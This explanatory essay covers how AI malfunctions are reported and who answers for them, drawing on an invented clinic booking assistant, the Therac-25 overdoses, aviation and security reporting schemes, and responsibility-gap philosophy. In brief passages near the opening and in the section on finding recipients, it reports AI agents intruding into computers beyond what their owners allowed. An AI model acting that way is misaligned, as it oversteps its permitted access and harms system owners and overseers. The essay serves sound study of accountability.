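# Reporting AI Malfunction and Dangerous Behaviour to Those Responsible, and Tracing Who They Are

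## What an alert has to do, and what it means to be responsible for it

AI systems sometimes fail after release in ways that testing did not catch. For example, a medical chatbot may play down an emergency, a driverless car may misjudge a pedestrian, or a program working unattended may get into a computer its owner never meant it to enter. Whether the same failure happens again depends largely on whether someone notices it and tells a person who can change the system. An alert is a message telling someone who can act on it that a system has malfunctioned, behaved dangerously or had an unexpected effect.

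Acting on an alert usually means finding out whose part of the system failed. A system is traceable if someone can reconstruct what happened at each step and who was answerable for it. AI products often lack this traceability, partly because one firm seldom makes the whole product. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes chains of companies that each run a component and pass data to the next, where typically no single company controls the result.

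### The clinic's booking assistant

Suppose a clinic answers its phones with an AI booking assistant. A software firm sells the assistant, which it built on another company's language model, and a cloud provider hosts it. A man rings to say he has had chest pain since the morning. The assistant offers him an appointment in a week, and he takes it.

The case is invented, but clinics do use such systems. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports that patients in the UK complained that an AI "receptionist" could not understand them, and that some gave up on seeing a doctor. The medical error is plausible too. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies,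 the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

That figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including a tear in the aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. A fault like that is awkward to report, because a clinic manager who rings the assistant and says "chest pain" may well get the right answer and conclude that the patient misheard.

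### Who may send or receive an alert

A developer (a "provider" in the EU's AI Act) designs or trains a system or model. An operator (a "deployer" in the Act) runs a system for a purpose. A supplier is a firm whose component or service others build on. The clinic is the operator, the software firm is a developer, the cloud provider is a supplier, and the model company is both a developer and a supplier. These categories overlap in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, counts anyone who produced "either the parts or the whole" of the system as a developer.

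Users, such as the caller and the receptionist who reads the system's bookings, deal with the system directly. Not all of them chose to, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) distinguishes people who encounter an AI system only because they must in order to do something else, such as apply for a job. The man with chest pain is in that position. Affected outsiders have no contact with the system but bear or witness its effects, like the man's wife or the doctor who treats him when he finally reaches hospital. A regulator is a public authority with power over the product or the clinic.

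The AI system itself can also send an alert. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through other software, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that would let them collect information about incidents and file reports. The proposal includes filters, because automatic reporting could overwhelm recipients with spurious messages.

### Flaw, near miss and incident

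A flaw is a defect or behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet. The assistant's tendency to give some urgent callers a routine slot was a flaw from the day the clinic installed it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The clinic has had one if the receptionist spots the booking, rings the man back and sends him to hospital in time. An incident is an event in which the system's behaviour causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. The clinic has had one if the man waits at home and has a heart attack. If the clinic had forbidden the assistant to book anyone with urgent symptoms, the call would have been an incident as soon as it ended, even if the man came to no harm.

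Organisations draw these lines differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database includes "near harm", while the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and the EU's AI Act require that harm has occurred. The paper also points out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. There is also no agreement on how to count incidents. If the assistant misdirects thirty callers at twelve clinics, that could be one incident or thirty.

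### Six steps, and how each can fail

For an alert to work, someone has to notice the event, recognise it as reportable and find the right recipient. The recipient has to accept the report, and someone has to act on it. The reporter and others at risk then have to learn the outcome.

American hospitals show how many harm events can go unrecorded or uninvestigated. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harm events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, then asked hospitals how they had handled them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 events never entered a hospital's reporting or surveillance systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Hospitals had captured the remaining 94. Among 48 captured events with enough information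 to judge, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to a change. Perhaps few of these events involved software, but the hospitals had an internal system for reporting harm, which many users of AI products lack.

Malfunctions go unnoticed when everyone relies on automatic monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The clinic's log would show a short call and a completed booking, which looks like success.

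Staff may also see an event without recognising it as something to report. In 46% of the events that hospitals missed, staff had not considered the event harmful, and in 18% recording it was not standard practice. Definitions varied so much that an event reportable at one hospital might not be at another, according to the inspector general's remarks in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. A conscientious receptionist might correct the booking without reporting the error, which would protect the patient but leave the flaw in place.

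Even specialists have trouble finding out where to send an alert. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and consulted 49 experts. It found that many researchers who look for flaws did not know which reporting channels existed, and that developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Large companies have similar trouble when they are the ones reporting. *Physicians for AI Safety* (Armitage, 2026) recounts that OpenAI told an Australian agency about an AI agent's intrusion by writing to a public inbox.

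The recipient may not act on a report because they rule it out of scope or cannot use it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and the location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Longer forms are more useful to the recipient but discourage people from reporting. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields, very few of which the receptionist could fill in.

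Accepting a report does not oblige anyone to act on it. Hospitals that chose not to investigate said that the harm was not preventable, that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that the harm was a known complication of treatment. A software firm might similarly decline to investigate on the grounds that language models make mistakes.

Finally, often nobody else learns the outcome of a report. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so a person who discovers a flaw common to many models has to write to every developer. In 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database began recording public responses from developers and operators, and Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of new incidents. The database draws mainly on news reports and would miss a private reply to a complainant. Still, having an identifiable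 company to blame did not seem to help, since many incidents in which a large technology firm was both developer and operator drew few or no formal responses.

### Why the clinic's report may stop at the software firm

Each party in the clinic case sees something different, and would tell whoever it already deals with.

| Party | What it could notice | Whom it would naturally tell |
|---|---|---|
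| Patient or family | The pain gets worse before the appointment | The clinic or an ambulance service |
| Hospital doctor | A patient who came late because he had a booking | The hospital's own reporting system |
| Receptionist | "Chest pain" beside a routine slot | The clinic's manager |
| Clinic | Several bookings of this kind | The software firm's help desk |
| Software firm | Similar complaints from several clinics, and call transcripts | Its own engineers |
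| Model company | Odd conversations, if its filters catch them | Its own staff |
| Cloud provider | Outages and load, not bad advice | The software firm |
| Regulator | What others report to it | The clinic or the software firm |
| The assistant | The caller's words | Whoever the software firm chose to receive its warnings, if anyone |

The clinic has a contract with the software firm but may not know whose model the assistant uses. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot tell who is involved. A company generally knows its direct partners and may know their partners, but not the companies further along the chain.

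The software firm then has to work out what went wrong. The system prompt it wrote, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins, may tell the assistant to fill routine slots first. Or the model may underrate symptoms whatever its instructions. The two may also combine badly. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in a chain can add its own prompt, often without the others knowing, so the firm may not have all the instructions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes three obstacles to passing on knowledge of a risk, any of which could apply here: firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when components interact in use.

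The easiest fix is to add a line to the prompt telling the assistant to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services. The clinic is satisfied and the help desk closes the complaint. That is enough if the prompt was the whole cause. But if the model was at fault, it may go on underrating breathlessness at this clinic and chest pain in other firms' products, and the model company won't have learned of the problem. The software firm has little reason to go further. It depends on the model company far more than the reverse, and Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers' service agreements commonly disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services. Habit is another obstacle. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), on AI hiring systems, notes that developers feel that work outside their own module is beyond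 their control.

### Four ways of being responsible

Asking who was responsible for the bad booking raises several questions at once. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is a cause, even if it isn't the main one. The test is whether it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The model's poor judgement could pass this test, and so could the firm's prompt and the clinic's decision to let the assistant book unsupervised.

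Responsibility by role consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Legal liability means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In English-speaking countries, such claims are often for negligence, where the claimant has to show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A contract rarely helps people who aren't party to it, so the patient could not ordinarily rely on the clinic's agreement with the software firm. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who did not cause the harm can also be liable. For instance, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong.

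Moral blame requires more than causation. The person must also have been able to act otherwise and foresee the consequences, and must have failed in a duty or in the care that people owe one another. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot bear blame or liability, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. "The assistant did it" may be true as a statement about causes, but it doesn't establish which people or firms are to blame.

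Mixing up these senses discourages people from raising alerts. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England that tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", since people hear it as blame. They think this worry is overdone as long as everyone remembers that causing an incident doesn't by itself make someone culpable. That might not reassure the receptionist, because the nearest human often becomes what researchers call a liability sink, taking the blame for a system that others designed. If her job description told her to check every booking between calls, she probably couldn't have done it, and Porter and colleagues treat achievability as a test of whether a role is fairly assigned. She is also the person most likely to notice the next error, and she has less reason to mention it if she was blamed for the last one.

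### Sending, receiving and acting

Responsibility by role includes three duties, which can fall on three different parties. Whoever learns of the event has a duty to send an alert, but they may not send one. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 harm events they had captured, and they reported 5. The duty to receive alerts means keeping a channel that people can find and having someone read what comes in. The duty to act belongs to those who can change the system, who may be separated by several contracts from whoever noticed the problem.

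The clinic's manager might have a duty to send an alert, and the software firm might have a duty under its support contract to receive it. Only the model company can retrain the model, and it may have no duty to the clinic. Ryan and colleagues, adapting earlier work on responsibility in high-risk systems, look for duties that nobody assigned, duties that two parties both hold, and duties that the person responsible was never told about. In the clinic's case, all three could occur. Perhaps nobody is assigned to pass complaints on to the model company. The clinic and the software firm may both have a duty to review transcripts, and each may trust the other to do it. The help desk worker who closes the complaint may never have been told that safety problems should go to someone else.

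## The Therac-25 accidents and the first reporting systems, 1976 to the 1990s

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Several hospitals alerted AECL, which repeatedly answered that an overdose was impossible.

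The Therac-25 could treat shallow tissue with an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. To treat deeper tissue, it produced X-rays, which required a beam current about 100 times as strong. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and if it was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a concentrated beam. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, relied largely on software for the Therac-25, and its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors.

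### Six overdoses

In June 1985 a woman at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, felt a red-hot sensation and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was not possible. The printout function was off, so there is no printout of the treatment data. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers called back three days later to say that it could not. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, where a normal treatment is about 200. Other hospitals heard nothing about the accident. AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that, until a lawsuit reached it in March 1986, it had heard nothing of the accident apart from "some rather odd questions" from the physicist. The patient had in fact sued by November 1985.

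Seven weeks after the Marietta accident, an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, saw the machine stop after five seconds, showing the message "H-tilt" and no dose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as was standard practice, and did so after each pause until the fifth, when the machine locked. The hospital reported the patient's injury to AECL, which blamed a faulty switch although it could not reproduce the fault. AECL wrote to four American users asking them to check the turntable by eye, without mentioning that anyone had been hurt. It later told hospitals that its modifications had made the machines safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Canada's radiation regulator wanted further changes, including a full shutdown whenever the dose rate was wrong. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

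In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped red marks on her hip. The account of this case mentions no error message. The staff considered several explanations, even X-raying her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes, and then wrote to AECL. The company replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it already knew about the Hamilton accident. The hospital recorded "cause unknown", partly because it believed AECL's claim to have improved the machine's safety by five orders of magnitude.

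The fourth overdose happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up to correct it and started the beam. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, and showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, already burned, was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she learned that something was wrong only when he pounded on the door. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says that when he asked about other overdoses, AECL's staff told him they knew of none. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April.

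Four days later the same operator made the same correction and saw the same code. This time the intercom worked, and she heard the patient moaning. Hager took the machine out of service, called AECL and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They found that the speed of her typing triggered it. AECL reproduced the fault only after Hager explained this. It then wrote to every user, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath. AECL did not tell them about the defect or the hazard, so the FDA, which had first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department, ordered it to write again. Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses.

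The last known overdose was in January 1987, again at Yakima. The operator saw "beam ready", then a pause with no dose displayed, and pressed "P". The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL investigated with the hospital's physicist and found a different software fault. AECL told users to check the turntable by eye, and sent detailed instructions nine days after the accident. In February the American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The Yakima staff connected the first patient's injury with the machine only after the new patient developed a similar striped burn.

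### Why "Malfunction 54" failed as a warning

The operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. A sheet on the side of the machine described code 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low, which would call for opposite responses. The display indicated a low dose because the concentrated beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it.

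The error code was also one of many. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions, which staff attributed to underdoses. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. AECL had classed the fault as a "pause", so she could resume treatment by pressing a single key, "P". That was a sensible response to the information she had, although the patients had better evidence.

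A timing error caused the accidents at Tyler. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it stopped checking for edits early in that period. If the operator corrected an entry in the remaining seconds, the screen and the turntable changed but the beam kept its old settings. A counter caused the second Yakima accident. It returned to zero on every 256th pass, and when it did, the software skipped its check of the turntable. Correcting one of these faults would have left the other in place. Leveson and Turner therefore argue that focusing on particular bugs is a poor way to make a system safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's later work on safety to AI.

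Without a log of the machine's internal state, investigators could not tell whether the cause was a wrong signal from a sensor, a wrong command from the software or the brief failure of a part. Users later asked AECL for a printed audit trail and access to the source code. AECL replied that the computer had too little memory for an audit trail, and it refused access to the code.

### Users compare notes

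Hospitals learned most of what they knew about the accidents from one another. Users of the older Therac-20 heard informally about the accidents at Tyler and began testing their own machines. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the same bug as at Tyler, but the Therac-20's protective circuits prevented an overdose, so the bug only blew fuses. He reported this to the FDA, which told other users.

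Therac-25 users formed a group in 1986 and complained at its first meeting about how little they had been told. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. In March 1987, the users, AECL, and Canadian and American regulators met to review all six accidents and drew up a list of changes in order of priority. A Canadian official who took part said they reached a consensus in one day.

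### Compulsory reports about medical devices

When the accidents began, US rules required manufacturers and importers to report serious device problems to the FDA, but hospitals had no such duty. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was then studying how much information about device problems was passed on. GAO's *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986) surveyed hospitals about the most significant problem they had had in 1984 with each of ten kinds of device, then traced each report from one organisation to the next.

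Chelimsky (1987) reported the results to Congress in *Medical Devices*. Of an estimated 1,175 problems, hospitals had reported 593, or about 51%, to anyone outside the hospital. Manufacturers had 12% in their central files, and the FDA had less than 1%. Many reports stopped at a regional sales office or an independent distributor, and hospitals had made 83% of them orally. Hospitals were less likely to report a problem outside if it had injured a patient, and the one death in the survey went unreported. The figures cover only devices that experts had picked as troublesome, in the year before manufacturers' duty to report took effect, so they don't describe all devices or the effect of that rule.

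The rule did not solve the problem. GAO (1989) found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers from which the FDA expected reports had filed any in a given year. GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor* describes a manufacturer that received at least 70 complaints linking its breathing monitor to deaths and did not fully report them. The FDA inspected the firm eight times between 1984 and 1989 but did not identify the under-reporting until four years after the rule came in.

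The U.S. *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* extended the reporting duty to hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities. A facility has 10 working days to report a death that a device has probably caused or contributed to, and must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. It has the same deadline for a serious injury but need only tell the manufacturer, unless it does not know who that is. The Act generally bars the FDA from naming the facility, and litigants cannot use a report in a private lawsuit unless the reporter knew it was false. FDA's *Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995) gave manufacturers 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*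 lists the same deadlines in the current rules, which also cover AI devices.

These duties would have helped only partly with the Therac-25. Marietta would have had to report its patient's burn only once staff suspected the machine, and the report would have gone to AECL, which thought an overdose impossible. No hospital would have had to report the daily malfunctions that hurt nobody. Someone also had to use the reports that did arrive. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the previous four years, but the FDA did not systematically make sure that anyone resolved the problems.

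### A neutral recipient in aviation

American aviation had already tried a voluntary approach. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, according to Hooey (2021) in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction as the TWA crew and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which quickly warned its own pilots, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, but the warning never reached other airlines.

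The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) therefore made the space agency NASA the recipient. NASA stamped the form's tear-off strip, which carried the reporter's name, and posted it back as a receipt, keeping no copy. NASA normally removed other identifying details within 24 to 48 hours. If someone reported within five days, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved. Accidents and crimes were excluded, and the FAA could still punish recklessness if it had evidence from another source.

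The protection has since narrowed. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within 10 days. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and the exclusions now extend to cases that show a lack of competence. The FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

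Two experts screen each report, and NASA sends warnings to whoever can correct the hazard, though it can't make them act. In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Pilots also get a monthly newsletter and a searchable database. Once NASA has returned the strip that identifies the reporter, it can no longer trace the report to ask for more detail. Hooey says the system is not meant for accountability or enforcement.

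### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Computer security got its central contact point after the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in November 1988. The worm used known but unpatched security holes, according to a post on the security mailing list Bugtraq. Researchers sent out fixes over the same network the worm was clogging, and some sites had disconnected to protect themselves. Make Tech Easier reports that a few institutions resorted to carrying tapes between buildings, and that several vendors still had no patches almost a month later.

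Communications of the ACM reports that officials at DARPA, the US military research agency, called for a team on duty around the clock. That team, the Computer Emergency Response Team (later CERT/CC), was founded at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. It became an intermediary between people who found flaws and the vendors who could fix them.

It was hard to decide when to tell everyone else about a flaw. Publishing it at once lets users protect themselves but helps attackers, while keeping it secret indefinitely puts little pressure on the vendor to fix it. Around 2000 one researcher gave Microsoft 24 hours before publicising a hole in its browser. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reports that CERT/CC decided to give vendors time before publishing. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and researchers have since adapted it to flaws in AI systems. CERT/CC could not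 order a vendor to repair anything, but a vendor that ignored a report knew that its customers would eventually read about the flaw, a prospect AECL did not face after the Hamilton accident.

| | US device reports after 1990 | Aviation Safety Reporting System | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The manufacturer, and the FDA for deaths | NASA | CERT/CC, which contacts the vendor |
| Compulsion | Facilities and manufacturers must report | None, but reporting can spare a pilot a penalty | None, but publication puts pressure on the vendor |
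| Confidentiality | The FDA generally withholds the facility's name | NASA removes all names | The flaw stays private for a time |
| Feedback | Notices and recalls, if the manufacturer or FDA acts | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Publication of the flaw |

The designs suit different reporters. A pilot who misreads an instruction may be the only person who knows, so a legal duty to report would be hard to enforce, and protection from penalties is more useful. People who find software flaws often want credit for finding them. Hospitals have reason to fear lawsuits, and without a legal duty many reported problems only when they wanted something repaired. Chelimsky found that they reported problems almost twice as often when the device was under a warranty or service agreement.

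### Why report counts are not accident rates

That warranty effect can make report counts misleading. If two models of infusion pump failed equally often but only one was under warranty, that one could draw nearly twice as many reports and look nearly twice as dangerous. The number of reports is roughly the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. An accident rate is the number of events divided by the amount of use, such as the number of treatments or flights. An analyst cannot calculate that rate from reports alone, because they show neither the share reported nor the amount of use. Multiplying all reports by the same factor would not correct the count either, because in the GAO survey people reported a smaller share of injuries than of harmless faults.

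Trends in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. Reports to the aviation system rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and NASA's *CALLBACK* put the figure in 2026 at more than 10,000 a month, but flying did not become that much more dangerous. A fall in reports can also mislead. When reports to a voluntary programme for charter operators declined in 2025, its organisers suggested better safety or seasonal effects, but warned that employees might be taking part less (AIN, 2025). One event can also produce several reports, and NASA does not verify what people send in, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

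Reports are better for discovering that a hazard exists and how it arises than for measuring how common it is. A single careful account from Tyler was enough to find the editing fault. Measuring how common a problem is requires actively collecting data, as the GAO did with its survey. The GAO recommended that the FDA explore regular reporting by a representative sample of hospitals. The health department objected that a similar effort in 1980 had failed because hospitals were reluctant and money was short, but the GAO thought hospitals had since become more willing.

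## Who is answerable when many people built the system, 1994 to 2021

Many people worked on the Therac-25, from programmers to executives, and it was hard to say who should answer for the overdoses. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the case when she asked why computing so often leaves nobody to answer for harm. She made her argument in *Computing and Accountability* (1994) and developed it in a longer paper in 1996. She used "accountability" to mean answerability, or stepping forward to explain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes from liability.

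### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum called her first barrier "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the person whose act came just before the harm may not have made the important decisions. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) describe four levels of the problem in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Companies often have nobody in charge of every development decision. Separate teams write separate modules, and some modules come from outside the company. Programs depend on other programs. When a system includes hardware, investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed, as happened at Hamilton.

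Machine learning involves even more people. Some choose the data, others train the model and pick the best version, and others monitor it in use. They often start from a model that another company trained, which is also the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing harm through these stages as a technical problem that engineers can solve.

"Bugs" are the next barrier. If everyone accepts that software has bugs, an error seems like bad luck, in Nissenbaum's words the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". As debugging tools improve, an error that was once unavoidable can become negligence. Machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because its developers expect some wrong answers. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its developers can excuse a missed tumour as part of the expected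 6%, and if accuracy falls in use, they can call that a bug. But whoever decided that 94% was good enough to release can still be asked why.

People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Once they find one explanation for an error, they tend to stop looking for others, particularly if the computer has taken over a job from someone who would have been answerable.

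Her last barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, and that makers of robots and self-driving cars blame users. The researchers recommend strict liability for some harms, which means a firm has to pay even if nobody proves it was at fault. This would compensate victims when so many people built a system that blame is hard to assign, although a firm could pay without explaining anything.

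### Machines that learn

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to find who is to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that when a machine learns, there may be no one to blame. Matthias starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions, so you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, although the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

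Matthias gives five reasons why this arrangement breaks down:

1. Programmers lose control as they move from writing code to training neural networks or evolving programs by simulated selection. They cannot read what the machine has learned or check it for errors.
2. After release, the machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour.
3. To adapt to changing conditions, a machine has to learn while it works. It learns by trial and error, so it will make mistakes.
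4. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it has better information or works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis.

He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. One of his examples is a lift system that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will improve, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

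The third premise would not apply to the clinic's booking assistant if the developer stopped training its language model at release, because the model would not learn from its users. The first and fourth still might, since nobody can read the model's reasons directly and the clinic bought the assistant to save staff time. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. This is a large concession, because developers who cannot foresee a particular error can often foresee errors of that kind, and can warn people or watch for them.

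Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the machine's action to a person, that person can answer for it and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be held responsible. Tigard also points out that people often fail to give adequate reasons for their own decisions, for instance because of implicit bias, and we still ask them for reasons. He proposes taking measures against designers, programmers or users after the event, or changing how we deal with the technology in future.

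The second half of that dilemma is close to much of Matthias's own view, since he also thought that nobody could fairly be blamed in such cases. The disagreement is partly about whether this is a problem and partly about how often it happens. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, doubt that measures against designers can be fair. Training starts from random numbers, uses data in random batches and ends with one of possibly billions of workable models. They argue that developers therefore cannot separate foreseeable outputs from unforeseeable ones, and must be responsible for all of them or none. They still deny that machines create a special responsibility gap, because they think people are no better at separating the consequences of their own actions in this way. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, agree with Tigard that people routinely lack full knowledge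 and control, but say that he does not explain what justifies holding them responsible anyway.

A report can make a harm foreseeable after a product is released, though this debate tends to treat foreseeability as fixed at release. The model company may have been unable to predict that its model would underrate breathlessness, but once a clinic has sent it a transcript, the next case is foreseeable. So a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes should be widest for the first harm and narrow with each report, if the reports arrive. A company that is hard to contact can stay ignorant for longer, so what it should have known also matters.

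### Degrees of responsibility and blame

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), proposes a way to measure responsibility and the part that knowledge plays in blame. Under the usual test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when there is more than enough to bring about the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet the votes caused the win. Chockler and Halpern therefore count something as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some other changes. If five voters had switched sides, the count would have been 6–5, and each of the six remaining votes would have decided the election.

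The degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party's act decisive. In the 11–0 election k is 5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of 0. A further condition excludes acts whose effect something else had already produced, such as throwing a stone at a bottle that someone else's stone has just broken.

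The same formula applies when people fail to report a problem. Suppose three clinics notice that the booking assistant offers routine appointments to people with chest pain, and none tells the software firm. A patient at a fourth clinic then dies.

If the firm would have fixed the assistant after a single complaint, any one of the three clinics could have prevented the death by complaining. No other change is needed to make its silence decisive, so each clinic has a degree of 1. If the firm acts only when two clinics complain, one other clinic would have had to complain before any one clinic's silence made the difference, so k is 1 and each clinic has a degree of 1/2.

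| Complaints the firm needs | Clinics that complained | Degree of each silent clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The degrees in the first row add up to 3 because they are not shares of a single total. The last row shows how one clinic's complaint can increase the responsibility of the two that stay silent, because either could then have made the second complaint needed. The firm's own rule also has a degree of 1 in that row, because the patient would have been saved if the firm had acted on the one complaint it received.

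Blame depends on what the party believed before it acted. Chockler and Halpern define it as the expected degree of responsibility, which is the average of the party's degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by their probability. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

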